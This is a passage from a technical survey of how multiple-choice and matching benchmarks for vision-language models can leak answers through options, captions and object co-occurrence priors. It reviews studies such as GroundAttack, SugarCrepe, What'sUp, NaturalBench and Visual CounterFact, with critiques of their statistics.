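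This largely removed the cue it was meant to remove. A language model that saw only the four options scored 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But both terms in the formula depend on text alone, so an answer about a swimming pool can be a relevant reply to a "why" question and still be obviously wrong for a photograph of an office. When the team removed the question from its model and kept the image and options, the model still scored 48.3%, compared with 63.8% for the full version. These are 2018 models trained on VCR's training items, so the exact figures are out of date, but the weakness comes from the method. A designer who reuses answers could add a third term for how well $r_j$ matches the image.

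### How often the image and options are enough

Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found the same weakness in newer benchmarks and called it "Easy-Options Bias". They tested five small open models (Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, MiniCPM-V 2.6, VILA-3B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny) on three sets of image questions and three of video questions. The models averaged 51.57% accuracy when given only the image or video and the answer options, and 61.11% when also given the question.

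Researchers used CLIP to pick the option most similar to the image, without showing it the question. It averaged 42.1% across six question sets, evidently because the correct answers matched the images better than the distractors did. For one of these sets, NExT-QA, the designers drew distractors at random from similar questions and had people verify them, so a distractor often describes something that never happens in the video.

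Zhang and colleagues also counted how many questions were affected. They say a question has the bias if at least one of the five models answers it correctly without seeing it, and "total" bias if all five do. By the looser definition, it affected 78.6% of questions in MMStar, a set of 1,500 items whose designers had already removed those that models could answer without the image. That sounds alarming, but five independent guessers would produce nearly the same figure on four-option items:

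$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5=76.3\%.$$

The proportion of questions that all five models answered correctly is much more informative. On MMStar it was 13.66%, while independent guessing would give 0.1%. Models do not guess independently, since they share training data and two of these five belong to the same family. But even if all five always gave identical answers, they could not all be right more often than any one of them. Pure guessing would therefore make all five right on at most 20% of NExT-QA's five-option questions and 25% of the four-option questions in another set, SEED-Bench. The observed figures were 27.17% and 35.38%, so shared habits of guessing cannot explain them.

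### Generating options that match the image

GroundAttack, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps each image, question and correct answer but replaces the distractors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first writes a detailed description of the image, or of eight frames from a video. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then uses the description, question and correct answer to write 128 wrong answers. It is prompted to make each one describe something in the scene without answering the question. Finally, an algorithm sorts the candidates into four groups by meaning, and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, picks the one in each group that best matches the image. The grouping keeps the four distractors from all being versions of the same answer. Generating candidates for both NExT-QA and MMStar cost $8.75.

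The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 20%, except on MMStar's original items, where it would score 25%.

| Distractors | NExT-QA, with question | NExT-QA, without | MMStar, with question | MMStar, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.56 | 62.31 | 62.53 | 40.00 |
| Random choice from the 128 | 65.57 | not reported | 63.33 | not reported |
| Best image matches overall | 51.80 | not reported | 52.20 | not reported |
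| Best image match in each group (GroundAttack) | 50.36 | 25.58 | 51.80 | 33.13 |

The method mostly worked on NExT-QA. Accuracy without the question fell almost to chance, and seeing the question raised accuracy by 25 points, up from 17. About half of the drop in ordinary accuracy came from generating new distractors, and the rest came from selecting those that matched the image.

The result on MMStar is weaker than it looks, because GroundAttack's items have five options instead of the original four. A fairer measure is how far a model gets from chance towards a perfect score, $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not see the question, its score on this measure barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.16. The average for all five models fell from 0.23 to 0.11, so the new distractors removed about half of the leak.

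Zhang and colleagues conclude that models now behave as if they were guessing, partly because all five answered correctly without the question on only 3.2% of items in each set. They give 3.2% as the figure expected from chance, but $0.2^5$ is 0.032%, a hundred times smaller. On MMStar's 1,500 items, chance would produce about half an item, while the observed share is 48 items. This excess does not prove that a leak remains, because some of it could come from models favouring the same options for reasons unrelated to the answer, but the count cannot support the claim that the leak has gone.

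### Are the generated distractors false?

Accuracy can fall because a benchmark has lost a shortcut or because some of its "wrong" options are right. GroundAttack has no step to distinguish these causes. DeepSeek-V3 does not receive the image, and the only safeguard against distractors that are true of the image is the instruction to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues inspected options by hand but did not measure how well people answer the new items.

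Some distractors may also be correct. The example question in DeepSeek's instructions is what a white dog does after going to the cushion. The correct answer is that it smells the black dog, and the sample distractors include walking towards the black dog and watching it. A dog that smells another dog has probably also walked towards it and watched it.

The results on MMStar are consistent with this. Its "coarse perception" questions concern the image as a whole, and they were Qwen2.5-VL-7B's best category with the original distractors, at 72.4%. They became its worst with GroundAttack's distractors, at 40.8%, while accuracy on questions about fine detail fell only from 60.0% to 59.2%. The original distractors for coarse perception were certainly weak, since the model scored 64.8% on those items without seeing the question. But two general descriptions of a picture can also both be true,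 such as "busy" and "wet" for a street, whereas two different counts or positions for the same object cannot.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B both described the images and took the test, so its own errors in the descriptions could have become distractors that it would tend to choose. This is probably a smaller problem, because the other models lost accuracy too. MiniCPM-V 2.6, for example, fell from 76.60% to 48.42% on NExT-QA.

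### Does the correct answer become the worst match?

Selecting the options most similar to the image may also replace one cue with its opposite. Each distractor is the best match from a group of candidates, while the correct answer has been through no such selection. Suppose that the correct answer matches the image about as well as a typical candidate and that each group has 32 members. If $u$ is the share of candidates that match the image less well than the correct answer does, the chance that all four distractors match it better is

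$$\int_0^1\left(1-u^{32}\right)^4du\approx0.94.$$

A model could then score 94% without seeing the question by always choosing the option that matches the image least. The real figure is probably lower, since correct answers tend to match images better than average. Zhang and colleagues report CLIP's score on the original options but not on the new ones, so their results don't show how large the reversed cue is. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's score on NExT-QA without the question may reflect this cue. It fell from 52.14% to 18.41%, which is almost three standard errors below chance with nearly 5,000 items. A model that preferred the best match would score below chance if the correct answer were often the worst match.

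A safer rule would vary how the correct answer ranks in similarity. For each item, the designer draws a number from one to five at random, then picks distractors that give the correct answer that rank. Over the whole set, always choosing the best match or always choosing the worst would be right about a fifth of the time.

### Changing one thing in the correct answer

A designer can more easily guarantee that a distractor is false by starting from the correct answer and changing something known. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) does this with puzzles drawn by a program. Each puzzle has one correct solution and four distractors, each of which breaks exactly one rule. In a maze distractor, the path may go through a wall, jump between layers where there is no portal, have a gap, or end at the wrong exit. The program has the maze's layout, so it can determine that each altered path is wrong.

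Each distractor is nearly identical to the solution, so a model cannot reject it for looking out of place. Errors can also reveal a specific weakness, as when a model often accepts paths with gaps but never paths through walls. TACIT has 6,000 puzzles of ten kinds, but Medeiros has published no model or human scores, so its difficulty is unknown.

Distractors that each change one attribute of the correct answer can reveal it. In TACIT's pattern puzzles, the missing tile has a shape, colour, rotation and count, and each distractor changes one of these. For example, the correct tile might have two red triangles pointing up. If the four distractors each change a different attribute, four of the five options have triangles, four are red, four point up and four have two shapes. Only the correct tile has the majority value for every attribute, so a model could find it without looking at the puzzle.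 The yes/no puzzles, such as whether two graphs have the same structure, may have a cruder version of this problem. The only distractor type listed for them is the opposite answer, so four options would give the same wrong answer and only one the correct answer.

When the options vary in two attributes, a designer can use every combination so that test-takers can't find the answer by picking the most common value of each attribute. If the correct answer is "a silver fork to the left of the plate", the distractors are a wooden fork to the left, a silver fork to the right and a wooden fork to the right. Each value then appears in exactly two options. One distractor has two errors and is easier to reject, but that seems a minor drawback.

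The same approach works for photographs only if someone knows what they contain. Changing "fork" to "spoon" does not guarantee a false option, because there may also be a spoon on the table.

### Taking the most similar image patches

The options can also be pieces of the image. In the simplest tasks in *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), the model sees a photograph with a blank square and has to choose the patch that fills it. The distractors come from elsewhere in the same photograph, so they are wrong except where the image repeats itself. The wording of the question gives no clue to the answer.

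The researchers chose distractors in two ways. For the first, they took patches at random. For the second, they sampled 64 patches, used DINOv2 (an image-recognition model) to compare them with the correct one, and kept the three most similar. A random patch is often easy to reject. In one example, the blank lay between a bird's grey neck and a green background, and two of the distractors contained the bird's eye and its beak. GPT-5 ruled them out and chose correctly. The table shows accuracy (%) on unaltered photographs for each kind of distractor. Chance is 25%.

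| Model | Random patches | Most similar patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.5 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.7 | 20.6 |

With similar patches, every model fell to chance. The scores in the last column look like fractions of about 100 items (23 out of 97 gives GPT-5's 23.7%), so the differences between models there aren't meaningful. The results are from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

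Unlike GroundAttack's team, Malagurski Törtei and colleagues also tested people. Five participants answered 200 items each, scoring 94.1% on the patch task and averaging 90.4% across all seven tasks at this level, which include blurred, rotated and heavily covered images. People could therefore identify the correct patch, so the models did not fail because items had several right answers. Supervised training on 100,000 images for each task helped only in part, raising Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 24.3% to 42.8% on the patch task and from 24.5% to 43.7% on average.

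A model that fails to tell similar patches apart may not have seen the details well enough, so the failure does not show that it relied on object priors. Enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side raised GPT-5's average on these tasks from 45.2% to 56.5%. The starting figure does not match the 31.1% in the study's main results, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but resolution clearly mattered. The comparison between random and similar patches is more useful for a test designer. A score of 60% with random patches seemed to show some ability to continue a picture, but that apparent ability disappeared once coarse differences in colour and content no longer revealed the answer.

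Another of the benchmark's tasks is to identify which of four complete photographs a street scene came from when half or more of the scene is covered. The distractors are neighbouring frames from Google Street View, turned by 10 to 20 degrees. They show the same street, so recognising the kind of scene doesn't help. With half the image covered, GPT-5 scored 42.9%, Gemini 2.5 57.1% and people 96.1%.

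Picking the nearest patches as distractors may create a flaw similar to the majority problem in TACIT. All three distractors are close to the correct patch but need not be close to each other, so the correct one tends to sit in the middle of the group. A model could pick the patch most like the other three without examining the photograph. The untrained models clearly did not manage this, but the one trained on 100,000 examples per task might have learned it, and the study includes no test without the main image. A designer could avoid the risk by first finding four patches that all resemble each other and then blanking out one of them at random. Each patch would then have the same chance of being the answer, much as each answer in VCR is correct a quarter of the time.

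### Balancing captions so that the wording gives nothing away

When the options are sentences, their wording offers a further cue. In many benchmarks, a model must choose between a true caption and a slightly different false one. Early benchmarks made the false captions by swapping or replacing words according to fixed rules, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse". In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two models that were given only the text. Vera scores how plausible a statement is, and the other model scores grammar. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP that were also given the image.

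To build a better set, they first asked ChatGPT for false captions that were fluent and made sense. People then removed those that were true of the image. If a man and a child are sitting on a sofa, for instance, changing "child" to "girl" may leave the caption correct. The last step balanced the set statistically. For the true caption $T^p$ and the false one $T^n$, each text-only model $M$ gives a gap:

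$$g=M(T^p)-M(T^n).$$

Each item has two gaps, one from each model, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. The researchers divided the plane into a grid and paired each cell with the one opposite it across the origin. They then discarded items at random from whichever cell had more until both had the same number. If the true caption is more plausible than the false one by 0.2 and more grammatical by 0.1 in 50 items, it is less plausible and less grammatical by about the same amounts in another 50. Choosing the more natural sentence is therefore right half the time. On the resulting 7,512 items, the two text-only models scored between 49% and 50%, and people scored between 97% and 100%.

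A common way to improve CLIP was to train it on false captions made by rule. With one kind of these captions, accuracy on old-style items with a replaced word was 94.5%, compared with 77.1% after ordinary training on the same photographs. On SugarCrepe's balanced replacement items, the accuracies were 88.3% and 84.8%, which showed that most of the apparent gain had come from learning to recognise artificial sentences.

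SugarCrepe is fairly easy for current vision-language models. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, report 94.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 94.3% for Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 81.0% for a standard CLIP. They built a larger set to find out whether models fail to recognise a single detail or fail only when it appears in a longer caption. They test the same change, such as "sofa" to "chair", in a short sentence and in a full description. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the true short sentence 89.8% of the time, and its accuracy barely dropped with the longer captions.

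Each false caption replaces exactly one object, attribute or relation. Language models and a list of common words supply the candidates. Filters then remove synonyms, broader and narrower terms, and things that look alike, such as a cup and a mug. They also reject any candidate that matches any of the photograph's Visual Genome labels. This comparison with the labels directly checks whether a distractor is true, although missing labels limit it just as they limit questions about absent objects.

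The next filter compares the log-likelihoods that language models assign to the two captions. It keeps a pair if they differ by at most 5 for objects and attributes, or 8 for relations. Those limits are loose, since a difference of 8 means that one caption is about 3,000 times as likely as the other. The filter also doesn't require the true caption to be the more likely one in only half of the pairs. In one group of items with a changed relation, GPT-2 still gave the true caption the higher likelihood 75% of the time.

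Gandhi and colleagues therefore added a balancing step like SugarCrepe's, with GPT-2 alongside a plausibility model and a grammar model. They repeatedly removed the items that contributed most to any imbalance until all three models scored close to 50%. Only 27% to 45% of the items survived, depending on the type of caption.

For items with four false captions, the distractors were chosen so that the true caption's likelihood rank was spread evenly from first to fifth. GroundAttack lacks an equivalent rule for image similarity. However, this method balances only the scores it uses. Before the final balancing, the grammar model ranked the true caption first in 8% of one group of items, where chance is 20%, so ruling out the model's top choice and guessing among the rest would have beaten chance. Removing items brought that figure to 18%, but GPT-2 remained at 14% on the same group.

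In a check of about 1% of the items, people chose the true caption roughly 94% of the time. The other 6% probably includes both careless answers and items where the caption marked false also fits the image. If human accuracy is the practical limit, a model that scores 90% on this set is only about 4 points below it.

Text-only balancing, like a blind test, also misses guesses based on the rest of the scene. "A dog is lying on a rug" and "A dog is lying on the grass" are equally natural sentences, but a model that recognises a living room will choose the rug without finding the dog. To prevent this, a designer could add a model that receives the two captions and a list of the other objects in the photograph, then balance its preferences in the same way. For every living room with a dog on the rug, the set would need a scene where the less expected caption is true. Such photographs are scarce,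 so this balancing would probably discard even more items than the text-only version did.

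## Controlling the objects in the image so that only the asked-for fact differs

Photographs that contradict expectations are scarce, but a designer can often make them. For example, they can put a mug under a table, take a photograph, then move the same mug onto the same table and take another. Both photographs show a mug and a table, so recognising the objects is not enough for a model to match each photograph to its caption.

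### Balancing the answers for each set of objects

Suppose the question is "Is the mug on the table?" and the designer wants 100 photographs, with "yes" correct for half of them. The table compares two ways to choose the photographs.

| Set | Objects visible | "Yes" photographs | "No" photographs | P("yes" given the objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mug and table | 50 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | Mug, no table | 0 | 20 | 0 |
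| Mixed | Table, no mug | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Balanced | Mug and table | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on either set. But a model that answers "yes" whenever it detects both objects scores 90% on the mixed set without checking where the mug is. On the balanced set, the same rule scores 50%. For a question with $k$ possible answers, the condition is

$$P(\text{answer}=a\mid\text{objects}=o)=\frac{1}{k}$$

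for every answer $a$ and every set of objects $o$ in the test. It has to hold for each set of objects separately. Fifty photographs of mugs on tables and fifty of shoes under tables contain "on" and "under" equally often, but the object names still reveal every answer.

### Keeping the objects and changing the relation

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduces What'sUp, a benchmark of 205 sets of four photographs of household objects. The researchers used a tripod and changed almost nothing between shots except the objects' positions. In about half the sets, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the others, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop. The model receives one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition.

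A model that relies on the object names chooses the same caption for all four photographs and scores exactly 25%. Its pair accuracy on opposites such as "on" and "under" is zero. Photographs from the web mostly show the usual arrangement, so a model can often guess the answer from the object names. On the spatial questions in VALSE, an earlier benchmark, the 2018 language model GPT-1 scored 27 points above chance without any image.

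The best of 18 models scored 47.8% on What'sUp in 2023, and many were close to chance. Newer models do much better. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reworded the items as questions such as "Where is the beer bottle?" and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model. The model averaged 70.6%, even though the inputs included up to five irrelevant images and an item counted as correct only if the model answered correctly under every rotation of the options.

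A model can score low on a balanced set for reasons other than priors. When Kamath and colleagues estimated how strongly each model favours a caption regardless of the image, and subtracted that preference from the model's scores, accuracy on What'sUp hardly changed. Some of the older models gave the same one or two prepositions for everything, and others seemed to guess at random. To measure the influence of priors, a designer could compare accuracy on "on" and "under" in the table photographs, since a mug usually stands on a table. The photographs of objects on the black tabletop can serve as a neutral comparison because those objects have no obvious usual arrangement.

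### Keeping the object and changing the action

Actions are harder to stage. In *Bongard-HOI*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) searched labelled photographs for people doing different things with the same kind of object. An item might have six photographs of people washing dogs, six of people doing something else with dogs, and one new photograph. The model has to decide whether the new one shows the action shared by the first six. Detecting a person and a dog does not help, because every photograph contains both.

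Missing labels are a problem in this design too. A person eating a carrot is usually also holding it, so a photograph labelled "eat" cannot serve as a counterexample to "hold". Jiang and colleagues merged overlapping labels, discarded unclear photographs and cropped the rest to one person and one object. They then gave each test item to three people and removed the 2.5% that all three got wrong.

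People averaged 91.4% on the remaining items, where guessing would score 50%. An action detector that had learned every action in the test scored 62.5%. The best system that had to learn the action from the examples scored 55.8%, or 58.3% when given hand-drawn boxes around the people and objects. All these systems date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

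The design balances the person and the dog but not the rest of the scene. People wash dogs in bathtubs and walk them on leads, so a model could identify the action from the tub or the lead. Cropping reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the person is often holding the object that reveals the action. A designer can measure the remaining problem by giving a model only a list of the other objects in each crop and asking it to name the action.

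### Crossing images with captions or questions

In *Winoground* (2022), a model has to match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Recognising plants and a lightbulb doesn't help, because both captions mention both. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) uses the benchmark's 400 sets and lists three scores. The text score requires the right caption for each image, the image score requires the right image for each caption, and the group score requires both. On sets whose two images came from the same series, people had a group score of 91.3% in 2022, while one version of CLIP scored zero.

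*NaturalBench* (2024) applies a similar idea to questions. VQA v2 had already paired each question with two similar photographs. NaturalBench also gives each photograph two questions, so the answers alternate:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Yes | No |
| Image 2 | No | Yes |

Neither the question alone nor the image alone predicts the answer. The benchmark has 10,000 human-verified items. The models tested in 2024 often gave the same answer for both images.

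This arrangement is weaker against object priors than What'sUp, because the two photographs need not contain the same objects. If only one of them shows a lake, a model can answer "Is the man fishing?" by detecting the lake. The question and the object list then reveal the answer together, though neither does alone, like the paired code words that partial-input tests failed to detect. *NaturalBench* has the advantage of using natural photographs, which nobody has to stage.

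### A worker and an excavator in safe and unsafe scenes

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) applied the balanced design to a safety question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to answer HAZARD or SAFE depending on whether a construction worker was close enough to an excavator to be struck by it. If a model has learned to associate workers near machines with danger, it may answer HAZARD as soon as it recognises a worker and a machine.

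Zhou started with real photographs that contained both workers and an excavator. Software cut out one worker, erased every worker from the scene and filled the gaps. It then pasted the cutout into two copies of the scene, beside the excavator in one and well away from it in the other, at about the same height in the picture. The scene without any worker served as a control. Zhou rejected 420 of the first 500 pairs, mostly because the worker was too small to identify. After a second round with larger workers, Zhou reports 355 usable pairs in total, although the figures for the two rounds add up to 351.

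The table gives the share of these images for which each model answered HAZARD.

| Version of the scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11.0% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | 76.1% | 100% |
| Worker near the excavator | 84.8% | 100% |

Adding a worker far from the machine raised Qwen's alarm rate by 65 points, while moving the worker beside the machine raised it by only 9 more. Qwen was right on about 55% of the images with a worker, and it got both images right in 47 of the 355 pairs. InternVL gave the alarm even with no worker in the scene, so its answers cannot show an effect of co-occurrence. It may answer HAZARD to any question about excavators and danger.

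The score for HAZARD was higher for the image with the nearer worker in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. But the scores were already so high for distant workers that the difference rarely changed the answer.

It is less clear whether Qwen recognised both objects in the edited images. Simple classifiers could detect workers and excavators almost perfectly from its internal activations on unedited photographs. But when Zhou asked Qwen directly about the edited images, it confirmed the excavator in 98.2% of them and the worker in only 61.7%. Where the worker was distant, it confirmed the worker in 54.6% of images but answered HAZARD in 76.1%, so in at least 21% it answered HAZARD without confirming that a worker was there. Failing to see the worker cannot explain most of the false alarms, because they nearly disappeared when there was no worker. Still, the edited images do not clearly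 show that Qwen saw both objects and ignored the distance.

Unedited photographs give clearer evidence. Zhou took 70 photographs in which annotators had marked a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, and 70 that showed a worker and an excavator without a violation. The classifiers found a worker in 96.4% of these photographs and an excavator in all of them. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes, so it was right 52.1% of the time. When a violation was compared with a safe scene, Qwen's score was higher for the violation in 55.7% of cases, where chance is 50%.

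A test with easier safe photographs would have hidden this failure. Zhou also recorded Qwen's answers on unedited photographs that contained only a worker or only an excavator, so it is possible to estimate what such a test would have reported:

| Contents of the safe photographs | Violations flagged | Safe photographs cleared | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker only | 92.9% | 98% | 95.4% |
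| Excavator only | 92.9% | 66% | 79.4% |
| Both, without a violation | 92.9% | 11.4% | 52.1% |

The first two rows are rough estimates because each uses only 50 safe photographs, drawn from other collections. But changing only the safe photographs moves the same model from near-perfect to near-chance performance. Many existing hazard tests mix different kinds of safe images, and many of those images lack one of the objects.

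Qwen does seem less likely to answer HAZARD when the worker is very far away. It answered HAZARD for 48% of another 50 unedited photographs, in which the worker was typically about six excavator-widths away, compared with 98% of 50 photographs of workers close to the machine. The two groups may differ in more than distance, which is why the edited pairs are useful.

### Exchanging the positions of two objects

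A designer can also keep the same objects and locations and change only which object is where. In the kitchen item, one photograph could show the fork beside the plate and the candle by the sink, and the other could show them swapped. Both objects appear in both photographs, so a model can no longer answer by choosing the only visible option.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested swaps of this kind on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. In the simulated LIBERO-Object tasks, the arm has to pick up a named item such as butter or soup. The training demonstrations always show a requested item in the same place. They used a variant that swaps the requested item with another and leaves the instruction unchanged, then recorded where the gripper first closed. The prior here is about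 where an object usually stands, not which objects appear together.

On five tasks, five of the six models never reached the requested object in 800 attempts. In 796 of them, the gripper closed at the object's old place, where another item now stood. The sixth model, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts. Some of those successes are doubtful, because in two tasks the object had moved to a place that appeared in the model's other training demonstrations. Excluding them leaves 28 or 29 successes, depending on which of the paper's two tallies is used. Over all ten tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the object 22.0% of the time and the others between 0% and 0.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, the six models succeed between 85.5% and 97.7% of the time.

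An exchange shows that a model relies on a remembered place, but not whether the scene or the object's name triggers the memory. The model might repeat the movement it learned in that scene, or it might connect the word "butter" with a location. Either way, the arm goes to the same wrong place. Zhang and colleagues separated the two possibilities by keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly went to the place of the scene's original task, while the three models of the $\pi$ family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

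How far an object is moved also matters. In a separate test, the researchers moved objects to new positions and left their old places empty. The model $\pi_0$-FAST reached 80% of the objects that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 3% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. Testing it only with small moves would greatly overstate how well it locates objects.

A model can reach for the wrong place even when it has information about where the object is. In one test, the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that generates movements was blocked from reading the instruction directly, so the instruction could act only through the image representation. Successful reaches rose from 29 to 64 of 200. When the instruction was instead blocked from entering the image representation, successful reaches fell to zero. So the model had some information about the object's new position, but a stronger habit often overrode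 it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route reduced successful reaches by only one in 200, which explains why ordinary tests do not reveal the habit.

### Adding objects that should not change the answer

A designer can also add a competing object without changing the correct answer, whereas the designs so far change the answer and keep the same objects. If accuracy falls, the added object has distracted the model from the evidence, provided that the object does not cover the evidence, change the correct answer or provide another answer.

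*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Idis. In one part, the model has to classify the single main object in a photograph. An image editor adds one to four other objects, with instructions to preserve the main object's identity, position and appearance. In the other part, software places extra figures around a geometry diagram without overlapping it. People checked the images, and the team regenerated or dropped those that failed. Pasting objects into the photographs had worked badly because models detected the editing and mentioned it in their output.

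The added objects fall into three groups. A birdcage is "aligned" with a bird but "conflicting" with a vehicle, and a television is "irrelevant" to either. With four added objects, conflicting ones lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy the most, while aligned ones had little or no effect. The number of added objects is the same in each group, so clutter alone cannot explain the difference, and the comparison is good evidence of an object prior. In geometry problems, however, irrelevant data tables did more harm than figures that conflicted with the problem's concept, perhaps because a table looks so out of place beside a diagram.

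*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, which covers charts, mathematics and other reasoning problems. Annotators made 100 examples by adding meaningful content that was true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. GPT-5.5 then wrote new editing instructions based on these examples, and an image generator carried them out. Experts inspected every result and kept 506 items. The table shows accuracy (%) for six of the ten models in June 2026. The drops were calculated from unrounded scores.

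| Model | Original image | With added content | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |

The smallest drop is six items and could easily be chance. OpenVLThinker is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. All five such versions in the study lost more accuracy than the original model did. The added content came up in 53.4% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones, which suggests that the content misled the model.

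The study has no control for the editing itself. An image generator may slightly alter a label or a line while it adds something elsewhere, and inspectors can miss this. A designer could control for this by having the generator redraw each image without adding anything, or by pasting the original evidence back over the edited version.

### Adding whole images

Adding separate images avoids this problem because the image with the evidence stays unchanged. Huynh and colleagues took 9,052 questions from five benchmarks and added one, two, three or five irrelevant images to each. They removed phrases such as "in the image" from the questions and used the new wording in every version, including the one with a single image.

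They also had to make sure that the added images could not be used to answer the question. CLEVR is a set of computer-drawn scenes, and the drawing program records every object, so the researchers could exclude any scene with the property in question. For three other benchmarks, they asked a vision-language model whether each candidate image contained any object from the question or could support an answer. If even one image did, they sampled a new set. The fifth benchmark, MIMIC, already came with irrelevant images.

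Average accuracy across Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell by 3.7 points with one added image and by 13.3 with five. Some of this loss might come from the longer input, so the researchers repeated the test with plain black images of the same size. Accuracy then fell by 0.9 and 3.2 points, which means the content of the images accounts for about three quarters of the drop with five added images.

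Finding the right image was only part of the models' difficulty. When the prompt specified which image to use, Qwen recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost with five added images. Removing the other images after Qwen had chosen the right one fully restored its accuracy.

These drops measure distraction in general, since the researchers sampled the added images at random rather than choosing ones that suggest a particular wrong answer. The screening also excludes the images that would test an object prior most directly. For a question about a mug under a table, that image would be a photograph of a mug on a table, but "Where is the mug?" would then have two correct answers. A designer could include the photograph if the question specified which image it meant, as in "Where is the mug in the second photograph?"

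### When the controlled scene is itself unfamiliar

Staging and editing can make a scene strange in ways that have nothing to do with the question. Kamath and colleagues noted in 2023 that an image search for a mug under a table, or to the left or right of one, found no accurate photograph. They also fine-tuned a version of CLIP on captions about spatial relations in ordinary photographs. Its accuracy rose by an average of 14.6 points on two matching tests but fell from 31.0% to 26.7%, close to chance, on What'sUp. They suggest that the different style of photograph or the unusual placements may have caused the drop. Another possible cause is that the model learned the usual arrangement of each pair of objects, which doesn't help on a balanced set.

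A control experiment makes it less likely that the models scored low because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers edited 25 of the What'sUp objects to be red, yellow, green or blue. Four versions of CLIP chose the right colour every time, but averaged only 31% when choosing the right preposition. So they could identify a colour in these odd pictures, and their difficulty was with the spatial relation.

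In other cases, the strangeness does affect the results. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis of *Winoground* in which 12.5% of the examples have unusual wording and 19.5% need complex reasoning. Human participants had a group score of only 41.2% on one small subset of items that depend on how people would normally interpret a caption. A model's failure on such items is weak evidence about whether it relies on priors.

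Findings from edited images may also not hold for real ones. Zhou trained a classifier on Qwen's internal activations to tell near workers from far ones. It scored 0.82 on edited scenes it had not seen (chance is 0.5), but 0.52 on the unedited photographs. The claim that Qwen represents the distance but fails to use it therefore holds only for the edited scenes. The false alarms are a much safer finding because they appeared in both kinds of image.

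A designer who has to stage unusual scenes should also stage the ordinary arrangement, with the same objects, camera and lighting. If a model recognises the mug on the table but not the mug under it, the style of the photographs cannot be the reason. Poor visibility still could be, because a mug under a table is often in shadow or partly hidden by a table leg. The designer can photograph a second object in the same two spots to see how much of the difference comes from the view. This object should be equally likely to be found on a table or on the floor, such as a cardboard box.

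## Making images that contradict what is usual

A mug under a table is unusual but easy to photograph. A five-legged dog, a blue strawberry or a hammer the size of a car is much harder to find, so designers edit or generate counterfactual images. Edits can delete an expected object or change an object's colour, size, shape or number of parts.

### From a red strawberry to a blue one

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset, Visual CounterFact. They first collected usual values. For colour, they used a psychological study in which people had listed the attributes of everyday things, and kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of participants had named the same colour. GPT-4o supplied typical colours for the categories of two image collections, which brought the total to 622 objects. The team left out objects without a strong usual colour,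 such as clothes, because no colour would contradict a prior about them.

Next, they searched Google Images for three ordinary pictures of each object on a white background, to remove clues from the surroundings. GPT-4o scored each picture on whether it showed the right object in the right colour, and on its background and realism. They kept the best picture of each object.

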